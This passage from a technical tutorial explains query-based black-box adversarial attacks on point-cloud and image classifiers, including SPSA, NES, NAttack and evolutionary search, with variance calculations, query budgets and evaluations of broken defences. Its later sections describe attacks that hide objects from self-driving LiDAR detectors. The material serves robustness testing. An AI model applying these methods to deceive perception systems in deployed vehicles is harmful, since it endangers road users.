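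Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) and natural evolution strategies (NES) shift all coordinates at once in random directions, so a few dozen evaluations give a rough estimate of the whole gradient.

### SPSA

SPSA is a general optimisation method from 1992. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack on image classifiers. The attacker draws an array v with one entry per coordinate, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and evaluates the loss at two probes, X + δv and X − δv. Here δ is the probe size, the distance that each coordinate moves. Let g be the true gradient at X and d = 3,072 the number of coordinates. Over a short distance,

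[L(X + δv) − L(X − δv)] / 2δ ≈ g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d v_d

This number is the slope of the loss along v, and it mixes all the gradient entries together. To estimate one entry, g_j, the attacker multiplies the slope by v_j. Since v_j² is always 1, the result is

ĝ_j = g_j + (the sum of g_k v_k v_j over all other coordinates k)

Each product v_k v_j is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the sum averages to zero over many random arrays and leaves g_j. For any single array, however, the sum is noise from 3,071 other coordinates. The attacker reduces the noise by averaging the estimates from n independent arrays. (From here on, n counts random directions, not points.)

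### Natural evolution strategies

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, start from a different quantity. They replace the loss at X with the average loss over a Gaussian around X:

J(X) = average over u of L(X + σu)

The entries of u are independent standard normal numbers, and σ sets the width of the Gaussian. Written as an integral, J(X) is ∫ L(Z) p(Z − X) dZ, where p is the density of the Gaussian. X appears only inside p, so taking the gradient with respect to X requires the derivative of p, which has a simple formula, and not the derivative of L. The result is

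∇J(X) = average over u of L(X + σu) · u / σ

This formula holds even where the loss has jumps or corners.

A direct use of the formula gives a very noisy estimate. The loss at each probe is mostly the constant L(X) plus a small change, and the constant contributes L(X) · u / σ. This averages to zero in the long run, but with a loss of 1 and σ = 0.001, the value that Ilyas and colleagues use, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 to every entry of a single sample. They therefore draw the probes in pairs, X + σu and X − σu, so that the constant cancels:

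ĝ = (1/n) · sum over i of uᵢ · [L(X + σuᵢ) − L(X − σuᵢ)] / 2σ

This is the SPSA estimate with σ in place of δ and Gaussian numbers in place of ±1.

### The full attack and where the two methods differ

One step of either attack on a point cloud runs as follows.

1. Draw n random arrays of the same shape as the cloud, with entries of ±1 for SPSA or standard normal entries for NES.
2. Evaluate the loss at both probes for each array, which takes 2n queries.
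3. Multiply each array by its slope and average the results to get ĝ.
4. Move the cloud by α · sign(ĝ).
5. Project every coordinate back to within ε of its original value.
6. Query the new cloud, and stop if the model misclassifies it.

Step 4 can use different update rules. Ilyas and colleagues use the sign of the gradient estimate and add momentum, while Uesato and colleagues use Adam, an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step using a running record of its past gradients.

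SPSA and NES differ mainly in the distribution of their random arrays. The original SPSA formula divides the loss difference by each v_j instead of multiplying, so it can't use Gaussian entries, which are sometimes close enough to zero to make the quotient enormous. For ±1 entries, dividing and multiplying give the same result. The ±1 entries also give every array the same length, and *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) proves that fixed-length arrays achieve the lowest possible variance as the probe size shrinks to zero. Gaussian arrays vary in length and do slightly worse, but in 3,072 dimensions their expected squared error exceeds the minimum by less than 0.1%, which no robustness test could detect.

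Experimental results match the calculation. Uesato and colleagues attacked an undefended ImageNet classifier with both methods and with ZOO, which estimates the gradient one coordinate at a time. They ran up to 300 steps on 100 images.

| Loss differences per step | Accuracy under SPSA | Under NES | Under ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
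| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

When a paper reports clearly different results for SPSA and NES, the difference probably comes from the probe size, loss or step rule rather than from the random numbers each method draws.

### What 2,000 queries buy in 3,072 dimensions

By the SPSA derivation, averaging n directions leaves the estimate of coordinate j with a variance equal to the sum of the other squared gradient entries, divided by n. The total variance over all coordinates is (d − 1)‖g‖²/n, where ‖g‖ is the ℓ2 norm of the gradient. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) derives the same figure for n = 1 and notes that it holds even when the slope along each direction is exact. A smaller δ therefore can't remove this variance.

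The alignment between the estimate and the true gradient is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect estimate and close to 0 for a random direction. The expected squared norm of the estimate is (d + n − 1)/n times that of the gradient, a result that *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023) uses to analyse the training of language models with SPSA. On average, the component of the estimate along the true gradient has the right length. Dividing that length by the typical length of the whole estimate gives

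alignment ≈ 1 / √(1 + 3072/n)

For n = 32 this is about 0.10. Reaching 0.5 takes 1,024 directions, or 2,048 evaluations, which is more than the whole query budget.

The accuracy of a signed step depends on how many signs are correct. If all the gradient entries have the same size, each estimated entry is the true value plus roughly Gaussian noise √(3071/n) times as large, so the share of correct signs is Φ(√(n/3071)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table applies both formulas to a budget of 2,000 queries, assuming a smooth loss, exact slopes and two evaluations per direction. It excludes the query that checks each new cloud.

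| Evaluations per step | Directions | Steps | Alignment | Correct signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 62 | 0.07 | 53% |
| 64 | 32 | 31 | 0.10 | 54% |
| 256 | 128 | 7 | 0.20 | 58% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 | 72% |

Sun and colleagues attack PointNet with SPSA and NES, using a "sample size" of 32 and a budget of 2,000 queries. The sample size could mean 32 evaluations or 32 pairs of evaluations per step, so their attacks took about 62 or 31 steps.

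With 54% of the signs right, the other 46% of the coordinates move the wrong way, so to a first approximation each step raises the loss by only 8% as much as a step with the exact gradient. At the step size of 0.005 used in Sun and colleagues' PGD attack, an average coordinate drifts 0.013 in the right direction over 31 steps, out of an allowed 0.05, while random errors typically move it about 0.028 in either direction. The final perturbation looks mostly like random jitter, which does little harm to PointNet.

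The calculation underestimates how many signs are right when many coordinates don't affect the model's output. If only 100 of the 1,024 points have a nonzero gradient, noise comes from 300 coordinates instead of 3,072, and 32 directions give the right sign for about 63% of those 300. The other points move at random, which changes the alignment but, to a first approximation, not the loss. With about 580 active points, as in Liu and colleagues' one-step attack on PointNet, 55% of the active points' coordinates get the right sign.

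An attack can also succeed with a poor gradient estimate. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and random signs for the rest, so about 60% were right. The attack still fooled an undefended image classifier on more than 60% of images at ε = 0.05. On a point cloud with equal gradient entries, getting 60% of the signs right takes about 200 directions, and 2,000 queries are enough for five such steps.

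CIFAR-10 images offer a closer comparison, because their 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each also give 3,072 dimensions. Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA reduced the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR-10 model from 94.5% to below 5% after 2,048 evaluations. About 2,000 queries can therefore be enough in this many dimensions when the model is easy to fool. Fooling an adversarially trained model requires more precise changes to the input, so the same number of queries may be far too few.

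A query attack can fail even on an undefended model if it runs out of queries. In *Prior Convictions*, NES failed on 22.2% of images against an undefended Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. Ilyas and colleagues had earlier attacked the same architecture with a limit of a million queries, and NES succeeded on 99.2% of images, even though it had the harder task of producing a chosen wrong category. The median successful attack in that earlier work took 11,550 queries.

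### Getting more from each query

Choosing better random directions can't greatly reduce the number of queries needed. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES comes close to the best possible estimate when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance and can make far fewer queries than the input has dimensions, so any large improvement has to come from outside information.

The previous step is one source of information about the gradient. Along the path of an NES attack on images, the true gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so an old estimate is still a good guide to the new gradient. Ilyas and colleagues carried a running estimate from step to step and corrected it with new queries. This cut the failure rate under an ℓ∞ budget from 22.2% to 11.6%. It fell to 4.6% when they also used the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar gradients. In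 a point cloud attack, momentum gives some of the benefit of reusing old estimates without extra queries. Using the similarity between neighbours requires a different definition of neighbourhood, because a point cloud has no pixel grid.

Low alignment also matters less when the attacker can take many steps. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* trained models with up to 66 billion parameters using a single random direction per step. It attributes this to the loss curving strongly in only a few directions, so that noise in the others does little damage. But those training runs took 20,000 steps, and an attacker with 2,000 queries can take only a few dozen.

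### Why averaging can succeed where the gradient fails

The estimates are less accurate than the exact gradient, but they have the advantage of using loss values at a finite distance from X, whereas the gradient describes the loss only in an infinitely small neighbourhood of X.

In the earlier example of gradient masking, rounding a coordinate's shift t to the nearest multiple of 0.02 left the loss flat around t = 0. NES estimates the slope of the loss averaged over a Gaussian, and this average includes the jumps at −0.01 and 0.01. If the loss would have slope s without rounding, the averaged loss with σ = 0.01 has a slope of about 0.99s at t = 0, so averaging almost completely undoes the effect of rounding. With σ = 0.005, the slope is 0.43s. With σ = 0.002, it is practically zero because the probes almost never reach a jump.

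Averaging the exact gradient over the same neighbourhood would not help. The gradient is zero on every flat stretch and does not include the jumps between them, so the average is zero too. Only differences between loss values capture the jumps. The same is true of the abrupt feature changes that occur when a shift swaps one neighbour for another in a kNN layer.

Finite probes can also give a nonzero gradient to values just below the maximum in max pooling. In the earlier example of lowering the maximum of 0.50 and 0.48, FGSM moved only the first value, because the exact gradient is 1 for the larger value and 0 for the other. SPSA with δ = 0.03 compares all four combinations of raising and lowering the two values, and in one of them the second value overtakes the first. Averaged over the combinations, the estimated gradient is 2/3 for the first value and 1/3 for the second. A signed step of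 0.05 now lowers both values, and the maximum falls to 0.45, the lowest a step of that size can reach. With a δ of 0.01 or less, the second value cannot overtake the first, and the average estimate equals the exact gradient.

With the correct probe size, an attacker without the weights can find adversarial inputs that a gradient attack misses. An attacker who has the weights can use the same idea. *k-Winners-Take-All*, a defence for image models, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that the defence's designers chose this discontinuous function to destroy useful gradients. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes a white-box attack that showed the defence was vulnerable. The attack used 400 PGD steps and averaging to estimate the gradient better.

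### The image defences that SPSA broke

Uesato and colleagues used SPSA to test whether published defences removed adversarial inputs or only kept the usual attacks from finding them. They define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the model's true adversarial risk and the risk measured with that attack.

One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Compression involves rounding, which makes the gradient of the full pipeline useless, so the original evaluation used adversarial inputs built on the undefended model. Under such a transfer attack, accuracy on ImageNet was 15% at ε = 2 on the 0–255 pixel scale. An SPSA attack on the compression and classifier together reduced accuracy to 0%.

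PixelDefend repairs an image by adjusting its pixels, within a limit, to make the image more probable under a generative model. The repair takes many steps, and the gradient vanishes when it is backpropagated through them. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, accuracy was 75% under the strongest attack in PixelDefend's original evaluation and 10% under SPSA. Each query had to run the whole repair, so Uesato and colleagues tested only 100 images. They warn that a search using more computation might find further adversarial inputs.

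Gradient attacks broke two other defences in the study without SPSA. One defence used a neural network to remove adversarial changes from an image and had won a competition against more than 100 black-box attacks. Its accuracy was 75% under a transfer attack but 0% when PGD used the gradient of the denoiser and the classifier together. The other defence resized and padded images at random. Averaging gradients over the random choices reduced its accuracy from 36% to about 1%. Query attacks can expose a weak evaluation, but they are rarely the most efficient way to do so when a useful gradient is available.

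Adversarial training held up against SPSA. A CIFAR-10 model trained with it kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is good evidence against gradient masking in that model because the SPSA attack was strong. Each step used 8,192 directions, which gives an alignment of about 0.85 in 3,072 dimensions, and the attack ran for up to 100 steps. At two evaluations per direction, that is up to 1.6 million evaluations per image, about 800 times the budget in Sun and colleagues' tests.

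A similar check on ImageNet gave much weaker evidence. Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models*, ran SPSA with 4,096 samples and 100 steps against three adversarially trained models, which kept between 59.6% and 63.7% accuracy. Under 100 steps of PGD, every model in their main comparison scored below 48%. Zoran and colleagues take the SPSA result as additional evidence against gradient masking, but acknowledge that the attack is too weak to show much about how the models compare. The attack is weak because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 4,096 directions give an alignment of only 0.16, about the same as 84 directions on a point cloud.

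### NAttack: learning a distribution of adversarial inputs

SPSA and NES move a single input step by step. *NATTACK* (Li, Li et al., 2019) instead adjusts a probability distribution until most samples from it fool the model. It draws each sample from a Gaussian with mean μ and fixed width σ, maps it into the valid range of pixel values with a tanh function, and then clips it to within ε of the original image.

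At each step, NAttack draws b samples, converts them into allowed inputs and evaluates the loss of each. It standardises the b losses by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, and then moves the mean of the Gaussian:

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + (η / bσ) · sum over i of (standardised loss of sample i) · uᵢ

Here η is the step size, and uᵢ is the random array used to generate sample i. The update moves the mean towards samples with above-average loss and away from those with below-average loss. Subtracting the average loss also removes the constant that NES cancels with paired probes, so NAttack needs only one evaluation per sample.

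NAttack differs from NES mainly in when it projects. NES evaluates the loss at probes that may lie outside the budget, takes a step and then projects. NAttack projects every sample before evaluating the loss, so each loss value describes an input that the attacker could submit, and any sample that fools the model is already a finished adversarial input.

Li and colleagues added the components of NAttack to NES one at a time and tested each version on a CIFAR-10 model that combines adversarial training with an encoding of pixel values as rows of bits. NES alone succeeded on 42.3% of images. The success rate rose to 54.7% with the projection moved inside the evaluation, 83.3% with the tanh mapping added, and 90.9% with the losses standardised as well. The complete NAttack reached 91.2%, compared with 76.1% for the white-box attack of Athalye and colleagues.

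The width of the search probably contributes to these results. NAttack's experiments used σ = 0.1 before the tanh mapping, which gives a mid-grey pixel a standard deviation of about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual budget was 0.031, so when the mean is at the original image, more than half of such pixels exceed the budget and clipping moves them back to its boundary. NAttack averages the loss over the whole allowed region, whereas NES with σ = 0.001 averages over a tiny part of it.

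Of 13 published image defences, NAttack succeeded on every image against six and on more than 90% of images against five others. The remaining two both used adversarial training. Against ordinary adversarial training, NAttack succeeded on 47.9% of images and the white-box attack on 46.9%. Against a version with randomised weights, NAttack succeeded on 75.3% and the white-box attack on 48.3%.

To get these results, Li and colleagues used 300 samples per step for up to 600 steps, or up to 180,000 queries per image, and tuned the settings further for images the attack had not fooled. A budget of 2,000 queries would allow six such steps. For a point cloud with coordinates from −1 to 1, a tester also has to replace the attack's mapping to the range 0 to 1 with a plain tanh.

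### Choosing the settings

The CleverHans attack library includes SPSA. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists four settings for it: the perturbation budget, the number of steps, the step size and the probe size. The number of samples per step, the loss and the stopping rule also matter.

If the probe size δ or σ is too small, a query attack fails in the same way as a gradient attack. On a staircase loss, both probes land on the same step, so the difference in loss is exactly zero. If many loss differences are zero, or all are close to rounding error, the tester should increase the probe size.

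A δ that is too large hides local detail and can reverse the estimated direction. Suppose the loss contains a ripple that repeats every 0.04 and rises at the current position. At probes of ±0.02, the ripple is back at its starting level, so the estimated slope is zero. At ±0.03, the loss is lower ahead than behind, so the estimate points the wrong way.

The gap between neighbouring points gives a natural scale for the probe size δ. SPSA moves every coordinate by δ, so each point moves by δ√3. At δ = 0.05 that is 0.087, more than the typical gap. Both probes then badly roughen the object, and comparing them may reveal little about the cloud the attacker wants to change. At δ = 0.01 each point moves by 0.017, which can still swap some neighbours but leaves the surface recognisable. A value of δ from an image paper is only a starting point, because pixel values and coordinates have different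 ranges. The safest approach is to try several probe sizes, such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, on a small set of objects and keep the one that gives the lowest accuracy under attack.

With a fixed query budget, using more samples per step makes each gradient estimate more accurate but leaves fewer steps. If the loss were linear, the best plan would be to spend all 2,000 queries on one estimate and take a single step of size ε. If all gradient entries also had equal magnitude, 72% of the estimated signs would be right and the loss would rise by 43% as much as under FGSM. Real losses are curved, so the attacker needs several steps. Momentum then recovers some of the precision lost by using fewer samples per step. Testing a larger total budget is more important than varying the number of samples per step, because if accuracy is still falling when the queries run out, the reported accuracy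 reflects the query limit rather than the model's robustness.

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for attacking a confident model, because both probes can give values that round to the same number. Uesato and colleagues instead use the CW loss, which is computed from raw scores, because these change more linearly than probabilities. An attacker who receives only probabilities can still compute the CW loss, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding scores, provided neither probability has rounded to zero.

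An attacker who receives only labels must first build a score. Ilyas and colleagues do this by adding small random changes to the input and counting how often the desired label appears, using 50 samples for each score. NES then uses the count as its loss. The extra sampling raised the median number of queries from 11,550 to 2.7 million.

For a deterministic model, the attack can stop at the first misclassified cloud. Uesato and colleagues continued until the highest wrong-class score exceeded the true-class score by 5, up to a limit of 100 steps. The larger margin requires more queries but makes a chance success less likely when the model's output varies between runs. When queries are limited, a tester should also check the prediction at every probe within the perturbation budget, since this requires no extra queries.

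**Noise from a randomised model.** Some defences add noise to disrupt these estimates. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) adds a small random change to every query, intended to leave most predictions unchanged but disturb the difference between two probes. The attack is especially vulnerable when the probe size δ is small. If repeated queries on the same input give losses with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in each estimated slope is about 7 at δ = 0.001 but only 0.7 at δ = 0.01. A tester can detect the noise by submitting the same cloud several times and comparing the losses.

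If the noise in such a defence is independent from query to query, its effect averages out over many directions. The estimate then approaches the slope of the model's average loss, which is what an attacker on a randomised model needs, although *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) argues that it no longer converges to the true gradient. Extra queries are better used on new directions than on repeating the same probes. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) shows in a related setting that new directions reduce both the noise in the loss and the error from having too few directions, while repeats reduce only the noise. A tester who controls the model can reduce the noise without extra queries by using the same random seed for both probes of a pair, so that much of the noise cancels.

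## Evolutionary search: keeping the perturbations that work best

In an evolutionary search, the attacker tries many perturbations, keeps the few that raise the loss most, and tries altered copies of those in the next round. SPSA and NES instead use each batch of queries to estimate a gradient and then discard the perturbations. Because evolutionary search doesn't need a gradient, it can work even on a model whose loss is flat almost everywhere.

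*GenAttack* (Alzantot, Zhang and Sharma, 2018) applied evolutionary search to image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 2,568 times fewer queries than ZOO, a weak baseline because it makes its estimates one coordinate at a time. GenAttack also succeeded against some image defences that transform the input randomly or with non-differentiable operations.

### One generation, step by step

An evolutionary attack on a point cloud keeps a population of perturbations, each with one displacement per coordinate, and repeats these steps:

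1. Query the model on every perturbed cloud and compute a fitness score, usually the loss. Stop if the model misclassifies any of them.
2. Select the fittest perturbations as parents.
3. Optionally, combine pairs of parents (crossover).
4. Mutate the resulting children by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
5. Project each child back into the budget.
6. Form the next generation from the children and a few of the best parents, so that the best fitness never falls.

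Crossover is the riskiest step. In *MoCo-EA*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the standard version for images, in which a child takes each value from one parent or the other with equal probability. They warn that this can break up a pattern that works only as a whole, so two successful parents may produce a child that doesn't fool the classifier. On a point cloud, it makes more sense to swap whole points, because swapping single coordinates could put a point where neither parent had it.

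If selection depends only on the ranking of the candidates, the scale of the loss doesn't matter. For example, cross-entropy and the probability of the true category rank candidates identically. A very confident model therefore causes problems only if rounding gives many candidates the same score.

### How it differs from NES

The name *natural evolution strategies* (NES) is misleading here, although *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) places NES in the same family as evolutionary methods. NES estimates a gradient from all its probes, and a probe that lowers the loss contributes as much to the estimate as one that raises it. Evolutionary search, by contrast, discards the bad probes and the information in them.

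For a linear loss, we can calculate how much accuracy the search loses by discarding the other candidates. Suppose each candidate adds Gaussian noise to all 3,072 coordinates. The best of 500 candidates raises the loss by about 3 standard deviations, while a step of the same length along the gradient would raise it by √3072, or about 55. The best candidate's cosine similarity with the gradient is therefore 0.055, compared with 0.27 for NES using the same number of evaluations.

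Evolutionary search makes up for this by running many generations. The table shows different ways to divide 2,000 queries, still assuming a linear loss, with only the best candidate surviving and no clipping.

| New candidates per generation | Generations | Alignment of the final change |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 62 | 0.28 |
| 1, kept only if it beats its parent | 2,000 | 0.41 |

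NES reaches 0.50 if it spends all 2,000 queries on one estimate. Evolutionary search comes fairly close with a small population, so a large population is a poor use of a tight query budget when the loss is smooth. Larger populations help when the loss has many local peaks, and they run faster on hardware that evaluates a whole batch at once.

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) falls between the two approaches. It draws candidates from a Gaussian, moves the mean to a weighted average of the best-ranked ones, and stretches the Gaussian along directions that have produced good candidates. For 3,072 coordinates, the full covariance matrix has about 4.7 million distinct entries, far too many to learn from 2,000 queries. In *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025), CMA-ES alone did not reach a satisfactory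 adversarial image, but it gave a gradient-learning method a fast start. CMA-ES suits searches over fewer parameters. *Recovering Black-Box Point Cloud Models from Pose Shifts via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) uses it defensively, to correct the pose of inputs to point cloud models.

### Mutation scale, starting point and premature convergence

Random steps partly cancel, so after G generations a coordinate has typically drifted by σ√G. σ should therefore be around 0.006 to use a budget of 0.05 over 62 generations. With σ = 0.1, 62% of the coordinates would land outside the budget in the first generation, and clipping would move them to its edge. In each later generation, about half of the coordinates at an edge would move away from it, undoing much of what selection had achieved.

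On a loss with flat stretches, σ can be too small for the same reason as the probe size in SPSA. If every child gets the same score as its parent, selection is random.

The population can start as copies of the unmodified cloud or, for more variety, as random perturbations spread over the budget. A tester who has the model's weights can also include the result of a failed PGD run. If the best candidate always survives, the search can't end with a lower loss than PGD reached.

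Premature convergence means that the population has become near-copies of one candidate before any of them fools the model. The best fitness stops rising, the candidates differ by little more than the latest mutations, and runs with different random seeds stall at different fitness values. Strict selection makes this more likely. If only five candidates survive each generation, all five will usually descend from a single ancestor within about ten generations, even if survivors are chosen at random. Keeping more survivors, increasing σ or restarting can help. If accuracy under attack stays the same after all three changes, the model's robustness becomes a more plausible explanation for the attack's failure.

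### Why generations are not queries

When each candidate is scored once, the number of queries in a run is roughly the population size times the number of generations. A population of 30 that runs for 100 generations uses about 3,000 queries, so a limit of 2,000 generations allows far more queries than a limit of 2,000 queries. Scoring each candidate in several poses, or several times on a randomised model, multiplies the total.

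Average generation and query counts can mislead even when a paper reports both. Kim and colleagues ran a standard evolutionary attack with a population of 30 on CIFAR-10 images. Under an ℓ2 budget, they reported averages of 25 generations, which would suggest 750 queries, and 28,052 queries. The averages differ because the generation count covers only successful runs, which made up 6.7% of attempts, while the query count covers every attempt. The figures fit if each failed run continued for 1,000 generations.

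Methods also differ in how much computation each generation takes. Kim and colleagues' MoCo-EA replaces crossover with a search along a curve between two parents. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it cut the average number of generations from 367.9 to 1.7, a factor of more than 200. Queries fell by a factor of only about 20, from 12,329 to 628, because each MoCo-EA generation needed around 370 of them. The curve search uses the model's gradients, so MoCo-EA is a white-box attack, and the 628 queries don't include the backward passes.

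In the MoCo-EA experiments, using a population helped much more against an image model that rounded pixel values than against an adversarially trained one. On the adversarially trained model, MoCo-EA succeeded on 40.5% of the correctly classified images and PGD on 39.6%. On the model that rounded pixel values to the nearest fifth, MoCo-EA succeeded on 53.8% and PGD on only 13.5%. Kim and colleagues report 0.0% for AutoAttack on the rounded model, but AutoAttack normally includes a query attack that needs no gradients, so that baseline may not have run as intended.

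### Moving a few points of a classifier's input

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020), in *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs*, tested evolutionary search on point cloud classifiers. They limited how many points the attacker could move rather than how far each point could move. Their method, differential evolution, creates a trial candidate by adding a multiple of the difference between two random members of the population to the best candidate so far. It then mixes the trial with an existing candidate and keeps the result only if it scores better. The mutations shrink as the candidates become more alike, and the search stops if they become identical.

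The comparison attack used gradients to choose the points and then moved them with signed steps. The table shows accuracy under untargeted attacks on ModelNet40, where PointNet had a clean accuracy of 89.2% and DGCNN 92.4%.

| Points moved | PointNet, gradient | PointNet, evolutionary | DGCNN, gradient | DGCNN, evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 62.4% | 58.8% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 33.5% | 33.7% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
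| 150 | 0.4% | 9.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The evolutionary attack used 100 candidates in each of 10 iterations, or about 1,000 queries. Its percentages are all multiples of 1/101, which suggests a test on 101 clouds, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The 30-percentage-point difference between the two attacks on DGCNN with one moved point is too large to be chance. The gradient attack missed many single-point changes that fool the undefended DGCNN, perhaps because Zhao and colleagues tuned its settings on PointNet and reused them for DGCNN.

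With 150 points, the evolutionary attack searches over 450 coordinates, and the gradient attack does better on PointNet. Zhao and colleagues found that running the evolutionary attack for more iterations helped only slightly. The gradient result suggests that the search method was the limit, since PointNet could still be fooled on many of the clouds where the evolutionary attack failed.

### LiDAR-Adv: a detector with zero gradients

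Evolutionary search has a clearer advantage when part of the system has no useful gradient. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) attacked the perception module of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving platform. They tried to make its detector, which has to find objects in a whole street scene, miss an object on the road.

Apollo first divides the scanned points into a grid of vertical cells by rounding their horizontal coordinates down. For each cell it computes eight features, including the number of points and the greatest height, and passes them to a neural network. As in the earlier rounding example, the count changes only when a point crosses a cell border, so its gradient is zero. The attacker also can't place points freely, because each one lies where a laser beam hits the object. Cao and colleagues therefore changed the object's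 shape by moving the vertices of its surface mesh.

The evolutionary attack starts with copies of a cube. It makes each generation of 500 candidates by adding Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) to the vertices of the previous survivors, without crossover, and keeps the five fittest. Fitness is higher when the detector is less confident that an object is present and when the shape stays smooth and close to the cube.

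For comparison, Cao and colleagues built a gradient attack called LiDAR-Adv. It simulates the laser scan with a differentiable renderer and replaces the hard count with a soft one, in which each point spreads its weight over the eight nearest cells of a 3D grid. The weights change smoothly as the point moves, so the gradient is no longer zero. The soft count differed from the hard count, and objects designed with it transferred poorly to the original system. They then made the weights change more steeply near cell borders, which brought the soft count closer to the hard count.

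| Attack | 50 cm object hidden | 75 cm object hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | 28 of 45 poses (62%) | 16 of 45 (36%) |
| Gradient, through the stand-in | 32 of 45 (71%) | 23 of 45 (51%) |

With 45 poses, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval is about 48% to 75% for 28 successes and 57% to 82% for 32 successes. If the poses were independent samples, a difference at least as large as the one for the small object would arise by chance about 37% of the time, and for the large object about 14% of the time.

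Both attacks probably faced the same poses, so a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but that would require knowing which poses each attack solved. In the case most favourable to the gradient attack, it solved every pose that the evolutionary attack did, plus four more for the small object and seven more for the large one. The probabilities of differences this large arising by chance would then be 12.5% and 1.6%. The results therefore show that both attacks work, but only weakly support ranking the gradient attack first.

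Cao and colleagues list no limit on generations among their settings, so the number of queries the attack needs is unknown. At 500 candidates per generation, 2,000 queries would cover only four generations. The success rates can't be converted into robust accuracy for a classifier, because hiding an object is a different task and the attack had no fixed ε.

### LiDAttack: genetic search with annealing

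*LiDAttack* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) also attacks detectors, but it adds a few points near the target object. Until the attack works, fitness depends only on the detector's confidence. After that, fitness also rewards points that lie close to the object and to one another, so that a small 3D-printed shape can reproduce them.

The genetic part selects parents with probability proportional to fitness and adapts the crossover and mutation rates. These rates are at their maximum for candidates with below-average fitness, then fall as fitness rises above the average, reaching zero for the best candidate. Coordinates are stored as 32-bit binary strings, so mutations vary greatly in size. For a coordinate between 1 and 2 metres, changing any one of the last 14 bits moves the point by less than a millimetre, while changing an exponent bit can move it outside the scene.

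After each round of genetic search, simulated annealing tries small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse candidate, with a probability that normally falls as a "temperature" is lowered. This can help the search escape a local peak, but the temperature has to suit the scale of the fitness. Chen and colleagues lower it from 300 to 1.4. Even at 1.4, the standard rule would accept a 0.1 drop in fitness 93% of the time, so the annealing would be close to a random walk.

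The table gives success rates for fully visible cars in KITTI, a dataset of real street scans.

| Points added | PointRCNN | PointPillar | PV-RCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 44% | 23% |
| 10 | 83% | 82% | 55% |
| 20 | 90% | 93% | 64% |
| 40 | 98% | 99% | 80% |

The attack generally succeeded more often on partly hidden objects, which have fewer points of their own. In an indoor test, a printed object at most 20 cm across caused errors 75–90% of the time, compared with 0–15% for a flowerpot or a box.

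Achieving these rates may require many queries. A population of 20 and a limit of 1,000 generations allow up to 20,000 evaluations, not counting annealing. Lowering the annealing temperature from 300 to 1.4 at 2% per step takes 266 steps. If Chen and colleagues anneal one candidate per generation, the maximum rises to about 286,000 evaluations, and if they anneal all 20, it rises to more than 5 million. Runs that succeed early use fewer.

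*LiDAR-SHIELD* (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack based on LiDAttack with at most 1,000 queries per target and 20 added points. On KITTI, the attack reduced the SECOND detector's mean average precision from 70.43 to 52.51, about 75% of the original score. A white-box attack that added 300 points did somewhat more damage, leaving 65–72% of the original score, depending on how far the points could move.

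The same paper contains a clearer case of a gradient attack falling short. Gkillas and colleagues used PGD and Square Attack against a network that labels every part of a street scan. Square Attack resembles an evolutionary search with a single candidate, since it makes random changes and keeps those that help. With the same ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network's score fell from 64.7 to 38.3 under PGD and to 19.5 under Square Attack with 1,000 queries. PGD took 40 steps of ε/40, just enough to reach the edge of the budget if every step went in the same direction, which may be why it lowered the score less.

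### Searching with labels only

The attacks above rank their candidates by score, which a decision-based attacker can't do. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) avoid the need for scores in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* by starting from an input that already fools the model, such as random noise, and then shrinking its distance from the original image.

The method is a simplified CMA-ES with one parent and one child. Each step creates the child by making a small random change to the parent and moving the result towards the original input, then queries the model once. The child replaces its parent only if it still fools the model and lies closer to the original. Successful steps widen the search along the coordinates that changed most, and later steps favour those coordinates.

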